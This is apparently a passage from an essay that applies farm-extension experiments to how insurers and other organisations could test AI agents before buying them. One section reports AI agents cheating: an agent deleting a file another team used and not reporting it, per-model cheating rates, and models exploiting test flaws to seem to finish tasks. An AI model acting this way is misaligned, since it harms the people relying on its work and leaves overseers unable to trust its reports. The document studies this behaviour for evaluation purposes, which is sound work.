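An insurers' trade association could likewise pay claims managers who already use an agent to teach managers at similar insurers, then test whether the learners know which claims the agent gets wrong and how to catch the errors. The association should choose whom to test, so that teachers can't coach only a few people. The researchers in Malawi surveyed different households each time, partly for this reason.

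The association should not copy the second-year reward, which paid for adoption. That made sense for pit planting, which had raised yields in earlier studies, but a claims manager paid that way would earn nothing for telling a colleague that the agent wasn't worth buying.

### Hearing from more than one person

An extension service can usually train only one or two farmers in a village, so it needs to choose them well. *Can Network Theory-based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues, 2018) tested whether farmers need to hear about a method from more than one person before they try it. Advisers trained two farmers in each of 200 Malawian villages, again in pit planting.

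In their model, each informed contact gives a favourable or unfavourable report, which is right with probability α. A farmer who starts out undecided and gets H favourable reports from D contacts then puts the chance that the method is profitable at:

α^(2H − D) / (α^(2H − D) + (1 − α)^(2H − D))

If reports are right 70% of the time, one favourable report raises the farmer's estimate from 50% to 70%, and two raise it to 84%. One favourable and one unfavourable report leave it at 50%. A farmer who wants to be 80% sure therefore has no reason to ask just one person, because even a favourable report wouldn't be enough.

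The researchers mapped who talked to whom about farming, then used simulations to find the best two people to train. If one contact is enough to inform a farmer, the two trainees should be far apart in the network so that they reach more people. If farmers need two contacts, the trainees should have friends in common. The researchers randomly assigned each village to one of these approaches, to a version based on the distance between plots, or to the adviser's usual choice.

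By the third season, someone other than the trainees had taken up pit planting in 85% of the villages where the trainees were chosen so that they shared contacts. The figure was 73% where the trainees were spread out or chosen by distance, and 54% where advisers chose them. Farmers who knew both trainees were more likely to know how to plant in pits than those who knew only one. But only about 10% of farmers had adopted the method after three years, and the experiment couldn't show that trainees with shared contacts led to more adoption overall than spread-out ones.

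An insurer might similarly want to hear from two users of an AI claims agent before taking a warning about it seriously. The two should have tested it separately, because two customers who repeat the vendor's figures count as one source.

### An afternoon or a whole season

Extension services often hold field days, where farmers hear about a new crop and see it growing. *Farmer Field Days and Demonstrator Selection for Increasing Technology Adoption* (Emerick and Dar, 2021) tested field days in 100 flood-prone villages in the Indian state of Odisha. The researchers gave each village 25 kilograms of Swarna-Sub1, a rice that survives flooding, for a few farmers to grow as demonstrators. An elected official chose the demonstrators in a third of the villages, and a village meeting or a meeting of women's groups chose them in the rest.

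Officials favoured their families and friends when choosing farmers. Choosing farmers at meetings largely prevented this, but the method of choosing had no detectable effect on how many other farmers later bought the seed. This may be because the farmers chosen by officials were otherwise much like those chosen at meetings. The result doesn't contradict the evidence from Malawi, where lead farmers differed more from their neighbours.

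Four months later, a charity held two-hour field days in 50 of the villages, chosen at random. Staff showed photographs of the new rice beside ordinary Swarna after a flood, and demonstrators described their experience. Farmers then visited a plot, except at the 29% of events where no demonstrator with a crop turned up. When sales teams later went door to door, 42% of farmers in these villages bought the seed, compared with 30% in the others. The field days cost $5.58 per attendee.

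Swarna-Sub1 was unusually easy to demonstrate because it yields as much as ordinary Swarna in a normal year and more after a flood, and farmers need no new skills to grow it. A one-day visit seems to work less well for more complicated methods. *How do farmers learn from extension services?* (Maertens, Michelson and Nourani, 2021) studied a combination of soil improvement methods in Malawi, including treating soybean seed with helpful bacteria. Some farmers ran a demonstration plot for a whole season, while others were only invited to a field day.

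3ie's *Strengthening soil management practices and access to markets amongst smallholder farmers*, a brief from the study's funder, reports that taking part in a plot raised adoption of the practices by 22%, while an invitation to a field day had no significant effect. A plot cost about $281 and a field day about $65, each for around 20 farmers. The design was only quasi-random, so the farmers who ran plots may have been keener from the start. Maertens and colleagues found that farmers' beliefs about possible yields depended on first-hand and local experience, and that these beliefs affected how hard they tried to learn.

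A longer programme also helped in Bangladesh. In *The Value of Information in Technology Adoption*, Islam, Ushchev and colleagues (2019) studied a way of growing rice in which farmers plant single young seedlings far apart and let the field dry out between waterings. In 120 villages, trainers taught a randomly chosen group of farmers for a day. In half of those villages, they came back the next year for two more sessions. Another 62 villages got no training.

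After one year, about 48% of trained farmers in both sets of villages used the method. A year later, the share was 33% where training had stopped and 46% where it had continued. Among untrained neighbours, 9.5% used the method in villages with two years of training and 6.9% in the others. Islam and colleagues attribute this difference to better-trained farmers giving their neighbours clearer information.

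A claims agent is more like these farming methods than like Swarna-Sub1, because staff have to change how they work to use it. An insurer is therefore unlikely to learn much from a vendor's one-hour demonstration. It would learn more from a trial that ran through the storm season, especially if staff decided the same claims separately so that managers could compare the results.

### What the demonstrations left out

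None of these five experiments varied whether farmers saw failures, and no other extension trial seems to have done so. The researchers mostly promoted methods they had good reason to think worked, and measured how many farmers took them up. In Bangladesh, farmers in the second year's training discussed what had held them back, but the training also included case studies of successful adoption, so some of the extra adoption may have come from the success stories rather than from clearer information.

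Beaman and colleagues came close to studying how news of a disappointing method spreads. Their trainees also learned to manage crop residues, for instance by leaving maize stalks on the field as mulch. In the first year 46% did this, but only 26% did in the second. The researchers concentrate on pit planting, partly because their model doesn't include farmers who give up a method, so they say little about whether neighbours noticed that the trainees had stopped.

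Adoption is also the wrong measure of success for a system that buyers may overrate, as the model in Islam and colleagues shows. Farmers in the model average a neighbour's report with their own initial expectation, and give more weight to more precise reports.

Suppose an insurer expects a claims agent that costs $50,000 to save $100,000 a year, but another user reports savings of only $20,000. If the report is vague and the insurer gives it half the weight, its new estimate is $60,000 and it buys the agent. If the report is precise and the insurer gives it three-quarters of the weight, the estimate is $40,000 and it doesn't buy the agent.

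Islam and colleagues assume that farmers start out thinking the method isn't worth the cost, so clearer reports lead more of them to adopt it. For buyers who start out too optimistic, clearer reports would tend to reduce adoption. A demonstration might therefore have succeeded even if it discouraged some insurers from buying a claims agent.

The table lists five rules for demonstrations, with the strength of the farming evidence for each.

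| Rule | Evidence from farming | For a claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choose demonstrators who resemble the audience | Partly tested, with mixed results | Use insurers with similar customers and policies |
| Compare old and new side by side | Inferred, since it was only one part of the Indian field days | Have staff and the agent decide the same claims |
| Let people watch for a whole season | Partly tested | Include the storm months |
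| Reward what others learn | Tested, but together with a reward for adoption | Pay teachers when learners can name the agent's weak points |
| Show failures as well as successes | Untested | Show wrongly decided claims and say who stopped using the agent |

The rule that trials and advisers should show failures as well as successes is based on laboratory evidence that people rarely think of cases they haven't seen. The inference is reasonable, but it has not been tested with farmers.

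### A tracker of agents that cheat

Side-by-side comparisons of AI models already exist. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website that shows how models perform on 17 sets of safety tests. One set measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, using the same 25 scenarios for each of 20 models.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a file store that several programming teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. An agent told to clear a backlog of claims might similarly close claims it hadn't resolved.

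OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Among Google's models, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. An insurer that knew only that its agent ran on "a Google model" would have little idea how often the agent might cheat.

Gray Swan says it publishes every result, so developers can't leave out bad scores as they could in their own announcements. The company keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train their models on them, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the tests are fair. Gray Swan sells AI security products, and AI developers have sponsored some of its public competitions. This may give it a reason to test their models leniently, although the published scores include some very bad ones.

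The tracker tests models, not the products vendors build on them, and it measures cheating rather than wrongly paid claims. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes work. That is plausible, but the insurer would still have to test its own agent.

Governments also publish such results. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in every one of its tests of what models can do. A model that exploits a flaw in a test can appear to have completed a task that it hasn't. A vendor's success rate could be too high for the same reason if nobody checked how the agent got its results.

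### Shared tests, public advisers and published pilots

Hospitals can share the work of designing a test while each runs it on its own patients, as four American health systems did with Epic's updated sepsis model. If a test cost $60,000 to design and $5,000 to run, twenty hospitals sharing the design would pay $8,000 each, while a hospital working alone would pay $65,000. With results from its own patients, no hospital would need a demonstrator that resembled it.

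Smaller hospitals may still need help running the test and interpreting the results. The Health AI Partnership, which Duke Health helped found with support from the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, shares advice on choosing and checking AI systems. But grants can end, and a hospital can't learn how often a system fails from advice on how to test it.

Small manufacturers have something closer to an extension service. In the United States, the Manufacturing Extension Partnership runs advisory centres with money from the federal government, the states and clients' fees. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed ending the federal share, which shows that such funding can be insecure. The European Union and its member states pay for European Digital Innovation Hubs, which let small firms and public bodies try a technology before they invest in it.

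These advisers have no AI agent of their own to sell, but their funders may want more firms to use AI. An adviser judged by how many firms adopt AI has little reason to recommend against buying a system, or to spend time with a firm that is likely to struggle. Funders could instead judge advisers by whether their clients can say how their system fails and what they do about it. This would resemble the first-year reward in Malawi.

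Published trials can show how a system performed over several months. In 2025 the British government published the results of two three-month trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software. In the larger trial, of 20,000 civil servants, staff reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade ran the smaller trial and found no robust evidence that time savings had made its staff more productive. A manager who had seen only the first result would have thought much better of the product.

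Taxpayers paid for both trials, and neither relied on customers chosen by a vendor. But three months is short, and people can misjudge how much time they save. An organisation might also decide not to publish a disappointing result. Registering a trial in advance, as Menkhoff did with the experiment on German firms, at least lets outsiders know that a result should exist. A funder could also hold back part of the money until the results were public.

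### Cost, influence and results that go out of date

Agricultural extension has a mixed record, so copying it may not work. Emerick and Dar note that at least 90 countries have used farmer field schools, which combine regular training with a field day. Yet a 2014 review found no randomised evaluations of them, and other studies mostly found that those who attended learned something but passed little of it on. In Malawi, more than half of the government's advisory posts were vacant in 2009, and each adviser in BenYishay and Mobarak's study was responsible for about 2,450 households. A public service for AI could also struggle to keep staff, because technology companies would pay them more.

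The cost may be easier to justify for insurers than for farmers. Suppose a trade association ran a year-long pilot at five insurers and had experienced staff at each one decide 1,000 claims again, at $20 a claim. Those checks would cost $100,000, or about $500 for each of the 201 firms that use the agent. In the earlier example, an insurer that wrongly skipped a control was $10,000 a year worse off. The checks would pay for themselves within a year if they led one firm in twenty to buy the control.

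Vendors could still influence such a pilot by choosing easy sites or giving them extra help. The association could reduce this by choosing sites at random from the insurers willing to take part, and by allowing only the support that ordinary customers get. It would also need to pay for the pilot, since a vendor that paid could threaten to withdraw before the results came out.

The hardest problem is how quickly AI systems change. Swarna-Sub1 had been on the market for five years when Emerick and Dar began their experiment, and farmers who came to a field day could buy the same seed the next spring. Gray Swan's tracker lists five new models from OpenAI and Google dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. The results of a year-long pilot could therefore be out of date before the pilot ended.

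A pilot could still produce a useful collection of difficult claims, with the correct decision for each. The association could run every new version of the agent on these claims and publish the results within days. It would need to keep the claims private so that the vendor couldn't tune the agent to them, and add new ones as insurers found new kinds of failure.
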